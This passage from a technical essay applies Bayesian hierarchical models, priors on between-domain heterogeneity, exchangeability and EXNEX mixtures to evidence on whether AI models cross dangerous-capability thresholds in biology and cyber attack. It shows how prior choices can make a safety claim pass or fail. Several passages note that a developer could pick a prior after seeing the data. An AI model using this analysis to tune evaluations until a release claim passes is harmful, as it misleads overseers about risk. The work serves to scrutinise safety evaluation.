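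These bounds are too low because they allow for every uncertainty except the one about τ. A full Bayesian analysis averages D's estimate over all values of τ, weighting each value by its prior probability times the probability of the data given that value. Larger values of τ contribute higher estimates and wider spreads. With a prior that puts 95% of its probability on values of τ below 0.98, D's upper bound rises to −1.65, or 16%. With a prior twice as wide, it rises to −0.93, or 28%, and the claim fails. The wider prior leaves about a quarter of the posterior probability on values of τ above 0.7, which the plug-in analysis leaves out.

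Estimates of τ are often zero. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) cites two surveys of medical meta-analyses, which combine several studies of one question. The outcome was the log odds ratio, the difference in log-odds between treated and untreated patients. The median τ was 0.28 in the survey that modelled the distribution of true values, but 0.00 in the survey that collected point estimates. A zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that studies agree.

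For analysts who want a single value of τ, Gelman (2011) describes work with Yeojin Chung and others on a weak prior that keeps the estimate above zero. This avoids complete pooling but still ignores the uncertainty about τ. Other methods report an interval for τ, but Cisewski and Hannig (2012), in *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models*, note that intervals based on the commonly used restricted maximum likelihood method tend to contain the true value less often than stated when samples are small. They add that the Bayesian alternative depends on the "delicate question" of the prior.

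### The inverse-gamma prior and Gelman's objection

For many years the usual choice was an inverse-gamma distribution for τ², often with both parameters set to a small number ε such as 0.001. It made computation easy, and analysts regarded it as neutral. The resulting density for τ is zero at τ = 0, rises to a peak whose position depends on ε, and then has a long tail. The peak is at about τ = 0.04 for ε = 0.001 and about τ = 0.8 for ε = 1.

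Gelman objects that the prior isn't neutral, because the results depend on ε whenever τ might be small. Making ε ever smaller doesn't solve this, because in the limit the posterior stops being a valid probability distribution. He demonstrates the dependence on ε with the eight coaching experiments. At ε = 1, the prior concentrates τ between 0.5 and 5 points and the posterior nearly reproduces the prior, so the schools' estimates shrink more than under a uniform prior. At ε = 0.001, the prior has an even sharper peak near zero and distorts the results further.

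In the four-domain example, changing ε from 0.001 to 1 reverses the verdict. The claim passes if the probability that α_D exceeds the threshold is below 5%, and that probability rises from 3.5% to 17%. The ε = 1 prior increased shrinkage in the school data but reduces it here, because a τ of 1 is tiny on a scale of test points and large on the log-odds scale. This supposedly neutral prior gives a log-odds τ below 0.3 a probability of about 1 in 67,000.

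Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, make a related objection to the inverse-gamma prior. Its density is zero at τ = 0, where the data remain fairly probable, so it pushes the posterior away from zero without any evidence. This effect is strongest where shrinkage would help most. In simulations, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found that the inverse-gamma usually gave a more biased posterior for the standard deviation than priors from the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy, but produced shorter intervals with similar coverage.

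### Uniform, half-Cauchy and half-normal priors

A uniform prior on τ treats all values as equally plausible, however large. It doesn't push τ away from zero, and Gelman recommends it as a starting point when there are at least about five groups. The prior needs at least three groups to produce a valid posterior. With three or four, the posterior has a long tail of unrealistically large values, as Gelman found when he reanalysed only the first three of the eight schools, and this leads to too little shrinkage. In the example, this prior gives an 18% probability that α_D exceeds the threshold, so the claim fails.

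He therefore suggested a half-Cauchy prior when there are few groups. This prior is nearly flat close to zero and declines slowly, so it discourages extreme values of τ but still allows them when the data strongly support them. Its median equals the scale the analyst chooses, and 5% of its probability lies above 12.7 times that scale. For the three schools, he used a scale of 25 points, slightly higher than he expected τ to be. This removed most of the posterior's unrealistic tail and barely changed the posterior at small values of τ.

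Polson and Scott support the half-Cauchy on different grounds, the expected squared error of its estimates. With 7 and 15 means measured equally precisely, it performed about as well as the James-Stein shrinkage rule, and better when the true means were close to the point the estimates shrink towards. Maruyama and Matsuda (2024), in *Minimaxity under the half-Cauchy prior*, later proved that with seven or more means the total expected error is never larger than without shrinkage. The proof does not cover four domains or means measured with unequal precision.

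A half-normal prior is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. It is nearly flat close to zero, but its tail is thin, with 95% of the probability below 1.96 times the scale. In *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman (2018) writes that he and his colleagues had moved from uniform priors to half-Cauchy priors, and then to favouring a half-normal with a scale of 1. With few groups, the thin tail keeps τ within a plausible range. But if the true τ lies far outside that range, a few domains don't provide enough data to correct the error.

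| Prior on τ | Close to zero | Tail | Probability that α_D exceeds −1 | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma on τ², ε = 0.001 | sharp peak just above zero | heavy | 3.5% | passes |
| Inverse-gamma on τ², ε = 1 | almost excludes values below 0.3 | heavy | 17% | fails |
| Uniform | flat | never declines | 18% | fails |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.34 | nearly flat | heavy | 2.0% | passes |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | nearly flat | thin | 1.3% | passes |
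| Half-normal, scale 1 | nearly flat | thin | 5.6% | narrowly fails |

The half-Cauchy in the table has the same median as the half-normal with a scale of 0.5, and the two give almost the same result despite their very different tails. Doubling the scale of the half-normal, however, changes the conclusion. In two medical examples with four studies each, Röver and colleagues also found that, for a given median, the shape of the prior had little effect compared with its scale.

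The full hierarchical model also needs priors for its other standard deviations, those for slopes, residuals, tasks and families of AI models. Gelman suggests giving several of them a common half-Cauchy distribution whose own scale is estimated from the data. In an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation, this greatly reduced the highest plausible values for the poorly measured standard deviations. Because the method pools information across standard deviations, it requires a further judgement that they are comparable.

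### How Röver and colleagues set the scale

Röver and colleagues wrote their guidance for meta-analyses of two to five studies. For τ, the standard deviation of true effects between studies, they mostly use half-normal priors, with a scale of 0.5 for log odds ratios. They choose the scale by translating τ into differences that a specialist can judge. In half of all randomly chosen pairs of studies, the true effects differ by more than 0.95τ. The odds ratios in a pair therefore typically differ by a factor of 1.6 if τ is 0.5, 2.6 if τ is 1 and 6.7 if τ is 2. For log odds ratios, they adopt earlier categories in which a τ between 0.1 and 0.5 is reasonable, one up to 1 is fairly high and anything above 1 is fairly extreme. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 gives the extreme category a probability of just under 5%.

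The four-domain example uses log-odds of success, which are a different quantity. Röver and colleagues have one example of this kind, in which they used four ulcerative colitis trials to predict how many patients would recover on a placebo. The rates in the trials ranged from 6% to 15%. Röver and colleagues expected these rates to vary more than treatment effects do, because the trials were designed to measure the effects, so they doubled the scale to 1. This puts 95% of predicted odds within about a factor of 9 of the centre. The claim about D narrowly fails under this prior, which is the closest precedent in their paper.

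Another of their checks is to calculate the maximum number of extra participants in D that the other studies could be worth. Even with unlimited data from unlimited other domains, that maximum is the variance of one participant's contribution divided by τ². At a success rate of 5%, the variance is about 21 on the log-odds scale, so the other domains can stand in for up to 234 participants if τ is 0.3, 37 if it is 0.75 and 9 if it is 1.5. An analyst who wouldn't accept studies of other domains in place of a 234-person trial in D shouldn't assume a τ of 0.3.

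The prior scale for slopes depends on the units of the proxy, so setting it takes an extra step. Röver and colleagues first choose a change in the predictor that spans most of the data, then judge how much its effect could vary. In a study of heart patients, they chose a scale of 0.5 for a change of 20 percentage points in pumping efficiency, which became 0.125 for the 5-point steps in the analysis. Similarly, a scale of 0.5 for a 20-point difference in benchmark scores would become 0.025 per point.

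Several of Röver and colleagues' examples confirm that a few studies provide little information about τ. In one, two trials of a drug given after liver transplants were compatible with values of τ from 0 up to 10 or 20, and the posterior for τ was very similar to the prior. They conclude that analysts must be willing to accept a result that mainly reflects the prior, and should use a more conservative, uninformative prior if they can't justify a scale. They also point out that a 95% credible interval contains the truth 95% of the time only on average over the prior, and less often when the true τ comes from the upper end of the prior's range.

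### Where a scale for threat domains could come from

Experts could supply a scale if asked about things they can picture. Few people have an opinion about a standard deviation in log-odds, but a biologist and a security researcher could consider two domains in which an AI model has the same standardised proxy score. If novices succeed 5% of the time in one domain, the experts could estimate how high the rate might be in the other. The difference in log-odds between two domains has a standard deviation of √2 × τ, so an answer of 11%, taken as the top of a 95% range, corresponds to a τ of about 0.3, and an answer of 30% to about 0.75. This method assumes that the experts know how tests relate to practical success in more than one domain, but with so few anchor studies, hardly anyone has had feedback on such judgements. If the experts all rely on the same few biology trials, their agreement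 adds little evidence.

Past comparisons of benchmarks with results in the field would be better evidence. An analyst would estimate the proxy–outcome relation in many areas, including harmless ones such as programming or medical advice, and base the prior for τ on how much the relations differ. The analyst would need to account for estimation error, which makes the relations look more varied than they are. This approach assumes that threat domains differ from one another about as much as the areas in the collection do, and that researchers publish their comparisons whether or not the benchmark predicted well.

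Medicine has enough studies for this. The first of the two surveys above, based on a large database of reviews, put the median τ for log odds ratios at 0.28 and the 95th percentile at 1.16. Even in medicine, Röver and colleagues question how well such data represent a new problem. For differences measured in standard deviations, another survey put the 95th percentile of τ at 2.43, which the same researchers considered rather extreme.

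The medical median τ of 0.28 describes how much studies of the same medical question differ. Using it for threat domains would assume that biology and cyber attack resemble each other as closely as repeated trials of one treatment. That assumption would be convenient for a developer, because the claim about D passes easily at this τ.

Differences between tasks within one domain could give a rough idea of how much domains differ. Röver and colleagues note that variation between hospitals in the same trial gives a hint about variation between trials, which is probably larger. The analogy is imperfect because a domain's height is an average over many tasks, and averages can vary less than single tasks do.

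Wherever the scale comes from, the analyst should fix it before seeing the anchor results. Röver and colleagues recommend this to prevent later disputes in drug approval, where different priors can support conflicting conclusions. Similarly, a developer who had already seen the data could make the claim about D pass by choosing a half-normal scale of 0.5 instead of 1.

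## The assumption that the relation transfers

A prior on τ describes how much the domains differ, but only under the assumption that D belongs to the same distribution as A, B and C. Without this assumption, called exchangeability, the anchors in other domains would not be evidence about D.

### What exchangeability means

Quantities are exchangeable if swapping their labels never changes their joint probability distribution. For the heights of the four domains, this means that

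p(α_A = a, α_B = b, α_C = c, α_D = d)

has the same value for all 24 ways of assigning the numbers a, b, c and d to the domains. Before seeing any anchors, the analyst must therefore consider "5% in A and 40% in D" exactly as probable as "40% in A and 5% in D".

Exchangeability describes the analyst's knowledge. It allows the domains to differ widely, even with a very large τ, but it fails once the analyst has a reason to expect a higher or lower success rate in a particular domain. An analyst who knew the domains only by their letters would have no such reason, but learning that A, B and C involve laboratory work while D needs only a computer would probably provide one.

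In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this symmetry leads to the top layer of the hierarchical model. Suppose the judgement of exchangeability would still hold if any number of further domains joined the list. The heights then behave as if each were an independent draw from one common but unknown distribution:

p(α₁, …, α_n) = ∫ p(α₁ | φ) × … × p(α_n | φ) × p(φ) dφ

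φ (phi) stands for the unknown features of the common distribution, such as μ and τ. A, B and C are informative about D because they help us estimate φ. If the prior on μ has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the heights of any two domains is 1/(1 + τ²), which is 0.92 for τ = 0.3 and 0.31 for τ = 1.5.

De Finetti's theorem doesn't imply that the common distribution is a bell curve, and it gives no value for τ. It also assumes an unlimited number of domains, and there are few threat domains. In a small fixed set, exchangeable quantities can even be negatively correlated. If we knew that exactly one of two domains was dangerous but not which, the two would be exchangeable, yet a low success rate in one would imply a high rate in the other.

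The claim about D can still hold if the assumption is moderately wrong. If the analyst expects D's height to exceed those of the other domains by δ, D's upper bound at τ = 0.3 becomes −2.08 + 0.89δ. The claim fails once δ is above about 1.2, which corresponds to expecting a 14% success rate in D when the other domains average 5%.

### Correlated capabilities and a common relation

AI models that do well on biology tests tend to do well on cyber tests too, which shows that capabilities rise together. Pooling the heights requires a different assumption, that the same standardised score goes with a similar outcome in each domain.

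A correlation can't establish that the relation transfers between domains, because it doesn't change when a constant is added to a variable or the variable is multiplied by a positive number. Changing the height of a domain's line adds a constant, and changing its slope multiplies by a number. Suppose every AI model's odds of success were 20 times as high in cyber attack as in biology. The log-odds in the two domains would be perfectly correlated, yet a model with a 5% success rate in biology would have a 51% rate in cyber attack.

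*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether evidence from one domain predicts ability in another. The researchers collected transcripts of AI models solving easy questions correctly. Another AI model compared the transcripts in pairs and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers then used these verdicts to predict ability on harder questions, including questions from other domains. Verdicts on coding transcripts predicted cyber ability, and verdicts on cyber transcripts predicted coding ability, with squared errors of 0.33 to 0.35. A baseline that gave every model the average ability of earlier models had squared errors of 1.39 in cyber and 2.14 in coding. Verdicts on maths and science transcripts did not significantly beat the baseline for coding or cyber.

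Even the successful predictions relied on anchors in the target domain. The researchers converted coding verdicts into cyber ability using seven or eight earlier models whose cyber ability they had already measured. The experiment supports the claim that capabilities rise together, but it didn't test whether a conversion fitted in one domain works in another. The asymmetry also fits poorly with exchangeability, under which equally precise data from any two domains would be equally informative about each other.

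### The case for borrowing

The same AI models produce the results in every domain. A model that invents facts or loses track of long tasks probably does so in chemistry as well as in cyber security, and novices in any domain can misread its advice. If one general ability also underlies most of a model's skills, proxies and outcomes in all domains partly measure the same thing.

Tests also tend to overstate practical ability for similar reasons across domains. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and are easy to score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its software tasks as "cleaner" than real work, and reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the work as a whole. If this gap is similar everywhere, an analyst who has measured it in three domains has some evidence about its size in a fourth.

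Refusing to borrow across domains is also an assumption. It amounts to setting τ to infinity, so after success rates of about 5% in three domains, a rate of 95% in the next would be no more surprising than it was before those results. Refusing to borrow is also not always cautious. If A, B and C had all shown success rates of 60%, few people would accept a release as safe in a fifth domain merely because nobody had studied it.

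These arguments make an infinite τ hard to defend, but they don't justify a value as small as 0.3. A general ability would mainly give the domains similar slopes, while the height of each domain's curve would still depend on how hard the realistic task is in that domain.

### Different bottlenecks

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), a review of tests at eight AI companies, lists what sceptics think biology tests miss: the physical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work, access to well-equipped laboratories, and the need to test a product repeatedly in the real world. A cyber attacker, by contrast, can do much of the work on an ordinary computer, and a program can often check the result at once.

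A manual-skill bottleneck can change both the level and the slope of the proxy–outcome relation. Suppose a task requires correct instructions followed by skilled manual work, and novices succeed at the manual part 10% of the time whichever AI model they use. A better model that raises the chance of correct instructions from 50% to 90% then raises overall success only from 5% to 9%. In a domain without the manual part, success would rise from 50% to 90%. On the log-odds scale, success in that domain is higher by about 3 with the weaker model and 4.5 with the better one, and the line relating success to the proxy is about 3.5 times as steep.

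If the well-anchored domains need manual work and domain D doesn't, pooling makes the estimate for D too low and the claim passes too easily. In the reverse case, pooling makes the claim harder to establish than it should be.

Ho and Berg are not convinced that these bottlenecks are decisive. They write that virologists do not rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They add that wet-lab trials can understate the bottlenecks by providing equipment that a real attacker would struggle to obtain, or overstate them by giving participants much less time than an attacker would have. Anchors in different domains can therefore have different biases, which the hierarchical model would treat as differences between the domains themselves.

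### Which domains get anchors

Researchers can anchor a domain most easily when a realistic task is legal, safe, short and easy to score, and these properties may be related to how often models succeed. As METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains, benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy for developers to train AI models on them. If the same holds for anchored domains, their success rates would be unusually high, and predictions for other domains would be too high as a result. The predictions would instead be too low if companies kept their most worrying results private.

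Suppose, as an extreme case of selection, that domain heights follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ and researchers anchor only domains in the lower half. The anchored domains then average 0.8τ below the overall mean, and the rest average 0.8τ above it. The anchored domains also vary less than domains as a whole, with a standard deviation of 0.6τ. If τ is 0.75, the analyst would see a spread of only 0.45, apart from estimation error, and would underestimate an unanchored domain by 1.2 on average. Correcting for this would raise the upper bound of the fifth domain from −2.19 to about the threshold.

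Neither the heterogeneity test nor the posterior for τ can detect this problem, because both use only anchored domains. In the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated, biology is heavily represented and autonomous operation is absent. An analyst who pools such studies to make a claim about autonomous operation has to argue that its absence is unrelated to how dangerous it is.

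### Evidence from tasks

Early evidence for a common factor came from attempts to fill in missing benchmark scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, borrowed a method that online shops use to recommend products. It gives each AI model and each task a short list of numbers, then predicts a score by multiplying the paired numbers and adding the results. Using half of the scores of 68 models on 16 tasks, the method predicted most of the others with small errors, even though the models came from many developers. It was less accurate at ranking, getting only 10% of ranks exactly right.

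This is evidence that capabilities rise together, since the predictions were also benchmark scores. The basic method estimates a task's parameters from results on that task, so it can't predict scores on a task with no results. Zhang and colleagues also found that published scores for the same model on the same task often differed by up to 10 percentage points, partly because testers worded their prompts differently. Some of the scatter around a domain's line therefore comes from the proxy.

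Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, studied how a proxy, a model's error in predicting text, relates to scores on 46 language tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of the relations, or 39%, were close to a straight line after a simple transformation. As text prediction improved, scores on the other 28 tasks fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

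Irregular relations are a more basic problem than a large τ. The middle layer of the hierarchical model assumes the same kind of line in every domain and lets only its height and slope vary. If the relation in one domain has a sudden jump, the lines for the other domains don't show where the jump will occur.

The relation could also change even if the task stayed the same. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found different trends for three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose smoothly in one study but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of the proxy. Anchors from a few similar AI models could hide a trend in the same way.

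The 39% is not the probability that a relation transfers between threat domains, because text prediction is a cruder proxy than a test designed for the domain, and many of the models were small. But METR found a similar failure with a more specific measure. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. This surprised METR, because the jobs seemed to require skills close to those in benchmarks where the time a person needs does predict success. Similar subject matter is therefore weak evidence for a similar relation.

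### Evidence from model families and generations

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used data on 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024 to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding details of a model's design and training data to its size and amount of training text improved the predictions by 3% to 28%. Models of equal scale therefore differ systematically. The analysis also suggested a trade-off between language and programming tasks, with the best balance when code makes up 15% to 25% of the training data. A model family trained on more code could be better at cyber tasks than expected from its general scores.

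This is only indirect evidence about the proxy–outcome relation, because a benchmark score already reflects many of these design choices. The transcript experiment provides more direct evidence. On coding, its judging method beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is encouraging for transfer between developers.

Transfer between model generations was worse. The models from early 2025 included the experiment's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judging method, calibrated on older models, underestimated the maths ability of the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the study's scale. Its average squared error was 6.20 for them, compared with 0.24 for three conventional models from the same period. In science, the error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 when the reference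 models were half a year old and 10.39 when they dated from 2023.

When claiming that a new kind of AI model lacks a capability, the dangerous error is to underestimate the model. An anchor study of an older model can have the right proxy score, as D's study does, and still be a poor guide to the new model's capability.

### Evidence from domains

METR compared domains by time horizon, which is how long a human professional needs for tasks that an AI model completes 50% of the time. In software, maths contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

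These gaps are large on the log-odds scale. METR's curves have an average slope of about 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length, and a factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so the log-odds of success on tasks of equal length differ by about 3.2 to 4.0. An AI model that succeeds at half of the software tasks of a given length would succeed at only 2% to 4% of computer-use tasks of that length.

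Standardising the proxy scores doesn't remove the gap. An average AI model has a standardised score of zero on both benchmarks, so the difference in success appears in the heights, α_d. A difference of 3.2 between two domains would be more than seven times the standard deviation of such differences at τ = 0.3, and 1.5 times at τ = 1.5.

The comparison exaggerates the typical difference because computer use was the most extreme case among the benchmarks for which METR could estimate such a horizon. METR also had only overall scores for OSWorld, one of the main computer-use benchmarks, so it assumed the same slope there as for software. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. As with unskilled hands in the laboratory, one missing skill can hold back an otherwise capable model.

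Domains have similar growth rates but very different levels, which suggests that they share slopes more than intercepts. This helps little with D because its only study used a model with the same proxy score as the new model. The slope therefore doesn't affect D's estimate, and pooling slopes alone would leave the upper bound at +1.47.

Nearly all of METR's results come from benchmarks. METR expects real tasks to be harder and doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. In the hierarchical model, a constant factor would change a domain's intercept, while a difference in rates would change its slope. The benchmarks may also overrepresent domains where progress was about to be fast.

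### Cyber attack in 2026 and biology in 2025

The anchor studies seem to show a large difference between domains. Mosk found a large effect of Claude Mythos Preview on real security work, while the large wet-lab trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant improvement on its main tasks. This suggests, but does not establish, that test scores translate into practical success more readily in cyber security than in biology.

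But the AI models came from different generations. If the studies in each domain cover only one generation, we can't separate the effect of the generation from that of the domain, as with model families. The generations probably differ a lot. GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, had a time horizon of a few hours. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

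Adjusting for proxy scores would solve the problem only if a given score meant the same thing in both generations, and the failure with reasoning models casts doubt on that. The participants also differed, since Mosk observed professional security teams and the trial recruited novices. A wet-lab trial with a 2026 model, or a cyber study with a mid-2025 model, would separate the effect of model generation from that of domain. Until one is done, the contrast only weakly supports a large τ and doesn't support a small one.

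### When calibration studies help

If D's own anchor is too small, a developer could supplement it with cheaper studies of D, such as trials in which novices only write plans. These studies are biased, because a good plan is easier to produce than a successful result. Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, worked out when biased studies can improve an estimate from a trustworthy one. They assume that

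trustworthy result = θ + error

biased result = θ + b + error

where θ is the true value and b is a bias that differs from study to study. The answer depends on what the analyst assumes about the distribution of b.

| Assumption about the biases | Effect on the estimate of θ | Effect on the stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Every size of bias is equally plausible | None | None |
| They average zero, and the analyst estimates their spread | Moves towards the biased studies | Falls |
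| The analyst estimates their average and spread from the same data | None | Falls without justification |
| The analyst learns their average and spread from calibration studies | Moves towards the corrected studies | Falls |

In the third row, the biased studies provide information only about the sum of θ and the average bias, so they can't improve the estimate of θ. The stated uncertainty falls anyway, because the calculation treats the fitted average bias as known.

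A calibration study exposes bias by applying the same biased method to a case with a known answer. For example, researchers can check a method for measuring whether phone calls increase voter turnout by applying it to calls that have nothing to do with the election. The analyst uses calibration studies to estimate the average bias, m, and its variance, v, then subtracts m from each biased result and gives it a weight of 1/(s² + v), where s is that study's standard error.

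Wu and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment on household water use around Atlanta. The full experiment gave an effect of −0.48, while 1% of the households gave −1.40, with a 95% interval from −4.89 to 2.08. Adding biased studies without calibration left the estimate at −1.40 but narrowed the interval to between −1.84 and −0.97, which excludes the full experiment's estimate. With calibration, the estimate was −0.58, with an interval from −0.90 to −0.27. The researchers constructed the calibration data to have the same source of bias as the biased studies, so the test shows how well calibration can work when its central assumption holds.

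Calibration assumes that the biases in the calibration studies and in the studies being corrected come from the same population. In AI evaluation, domains with both plan-writing trials and anchor studies could be used for calibration, since the difference between the two results shows how much the plans overstate success. If these domains require laboratory work, plans may overstate success greatly because they skip the manual part. Subtracting the same bias from a plan-writing trial in cyber security would then understate the danger of cyber attack. Calibration therefore still requires an exchangeability assumption, but about the domains' biases rather than their capability levels.

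The guarantee also requires many calibration studies. If biases vary across domains with a standard deviation of 1 and each is measured with a standard error of 0.4, the average bias estimated from three calibrating domains has a standard error of √((1² + 0.4²)/3) = 0.62. More plan-writing trials in domain D don't reduce this error, and the formula for the stated uncertainty leaves it out.

### Domain covariates

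If a known property makes a domain's success rate higher or lower, the analyst can include it in the hierarchical model as a covariate:

α_d = μ + δ × z_d + u_d, with u_d ~ Normal(0, τ²)

For example, z_d could be 1 for domains that need only a computer and 0 for those that need laboratory work. Then δ is the average difference in height between the two kinds of domain, and exchangeability has to hold only for u_d, the part of each height that the covariate doesn't explain. This is a much weaker assumption, and with dozens of domains it would be a good fix.

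With four domains, the result depends mainly on how the analyst classifies D. The table keeps τ at 0.3.

| Assumption about D | D's estimate | D's upper bound | Claim (threshold −1, or 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable with A, B and C | −2.73 (6%) | −2.08 (11%) | passes |
| Same kind as C, different from A and B | −2.36 (9%) | −1.50 (18%) | passes |
| Experts expect D to be higher by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.7 | −1.53 (18%) | −0.42 (40%) | fails |
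| The only domain of its kind, with nothing known about δ | −0.50 (38%) | +1.47 (81%) | fails |

In the second row, D borrows only from C. The estimate of δ is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.6, so the data can't show whether the covariate matters. In the last row, D's own study is the only evidence about δ, so the covariate cancels all borrowing. The third row avoids this with an informative prior, but the verdict then depends on the experts' judgement.

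Four domains can be split into two groups in only seven ways, which means many different properties produce the same split. D might be the only domain without laboratory work, the only one with immediate feedback and the only one whose study used a recent AI model. The anchor studies can't show which of these properties explains a high result in D, although each has different implications for the next model or domain.

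A covariate also uses up information about τ. Even if all four heights were known exactly, one covariate would leave only as much information as three domains provide without it. With two covariates, the upper end of the interval for τ would be 32 times the observed spread. Such an estimate can be very uncertain even without covariates. In the transcript experiment, which included 16 AI models in each of four domains, the researchers estimated that the relative error of the judging method varied between domains with a standard deviation of 0.62 on a logarithmic scale (95% credible interval 0.12 to 1.22). The *Cochrane Handbook*, the standard guide to medical reviews, generally advises against regressions on study characteristics with fewer than ten studies.

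Covariates for tasks are more promising because each domain contains many tasks. Some biology tasks need only a computer, and some cyber attacks require physical access to a building. If researchers anchored both kinds of task in the same domain, with the same AI model and similar participants, they could estimate the effect of physical work without comparing biology with cyber security. The analyst would still have to assume that physical work lowers success by a similar amount in D, but results from a few domains with both kinds of task would provide a first check on that assumption.

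## Models that limit borrowing

A covariate accounts for a difference the analyst can identify, but D may also differ from A, B and C for a reason nobody has identified. The models below let D borrow less, or nothing, when its own results differ from the rest. Most of these models come from medicine, especially basket trials, which test one cancer drug on patients with several types of tumour. Each tumour type is a "basket" with few patients, much as each threat domain has few anchors.

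### The exchangeable/non-exchangeable mixture

Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed the exchangeable/non-exchangeable mixture, EXNEX for short, in 2016. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2024), in *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing*, describe it as an ordinary hierarchical model with an exit for each basket. For domain D, it reads

with probability π: α_D ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

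with probability 1 − π: α_D ~ Normal(m, v²)

The first line is the exchangeable part, in which D shares a common distribution with the other domains. The second is the non-exchangeable part, in which the analyst sets the centre m and standard deviation v for D alone. According to Daniells and colleagues, analysts usually fix π at 0.5 because they rarely know in advance how likely a basket is to be exchangeable.

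In the example, π is 0.5, τ is 0.3, and the non-exchangeable part is centred at the threshold, −1, with a standard deviation of 2. To keep the arithmetic short, only D can be non-exchangeable. The calculation compares how well each part predicted the result of D's study, which was −0.5 with a standard error of 1.2.

As before, A, B and C alone predict a height of −3.00 for D, with a standard deviation of 0.42. In the exchangeable part, adding the study's own error gives a predicted result of −3.00 with a standard deviation of √(0.42² + 1.2²) = 1.27. The bell curve with these values has a height of 0.045 at −0.5. The non-exchangeable part predicts −1 with a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.2²) = 2.33, and its curve has a height of 0.167 at −0.5. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight on borrowing is

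0.5 × 0.045 / (0.5 × 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.167) = 0.21

D's study therefore cuts the weight on borrowing from 0.50 to 0.21. If the model also lets A, B and C leave the exchangeable group, and μ has the same prior as the non-exchangeable part, the weight is 0.24.

Each part also has its own posterior for α_D. With borrowing, it is centered at −2.73 with a standard deviation of 0.39, as in the original pooled analysis. Without borrowing, it is centered at −0.63 with a standard deviation of 1.03, and 64% of it lies above the threshold. The final posterior weights the two at 0.21 and 0.79, so the probability that α_D exceeds the threshold is 0.79 × 64%, or about 50%. The upper bound is +0.94, which corresponds to a success rate of 72%, and the claim that passed comfortably under full exchangeability now fails.

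The analyst must still choose τ when using EXNEX. At τ = 0.75, the exchangeable part fits D's result better, so the weight on borrowing rises to 0.28, but the borrowed estimate is also higher and less certain. The probability of exceeding the threshold is 48%, close to the earlier figure.

### Why a vaguer alternative increases borrowing

Giving the non-exchangeable part a standard deviation of 10 or 50 instead of 2 favours transfer. An analyst who knows nothing about D might prefer the larger values because they look more neutral.

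| Standard deviation of the non-exchangeable part | Posterior weight on borrowing | Probability that α_D exceeds −1 | D's upper bound | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 50% | +0.94 (72%) | fails |
| 10 | 0.53 | 31% | +0.97 (73%) | fails |
| 50 | 0.85 | 10% | +0.01 (50%) | fails |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.6% | −2.05 (11%) | passes |

Every row uses the same anchors and prior weight. The claim begins to pass at a standard deviation of about 108, although D's study differs from the other domains by as much as before.

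The probabilities of all possible results must add up to 1, so a wider distribution gives less to each. Once v is large, the height of the non-exchangeable curve at any realistic result is about 0.4/v, so doubling v halves it. At v = 50, the "neutral" non-exchangeable part puts 89% of its probability on success rates below 0.1% or above 99.9%, so D's moderate result is strong evidence against it. The exchangeable part also predicted D's result badly, missing by about two standard deviations, but it still gave that result a higher probability density than the non-exchangeable part did.

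Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley effect. In its classic form, the analyst tests whether a quantity is exactly zero, putting half the prior probability on zero and spreading the other half over a bell curve around it. As the bell curve widens, the posterior probability of zero approaches 1 whatever the data are. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) argues that this isn't really a paradox, because the widening curve puts ever less probability on any finite range. In the limit, only the half at exactly zero remains, and the posterior follows from that prior. If the analyst expresses ignorance with a flat density of fixed height instead of a widening bell curve, the posterior probability of zero in the same problem can never exceed about 0.285.

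Neuenschwander and colleagues avoid very vague alternatives. In their method, as Daniells and colleagues report it, the analyst guesses a plausible success rate ρ for the basket, centres the non-exchangeable part on the log-odds of ρ and sets the variance to 1/ρ + 1/(1 − ρ), which corresponds to the information from one participant. A guess of 27% for D gives a standard deviation of 2.3 and a posterior weight on borrowing of 0.23. A guess of 5% gives a standard deviation of 4.6 and a weight of 0.38, so the analyst could still pick a guess to favour more or less borrowing.

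### Robust mixture priors

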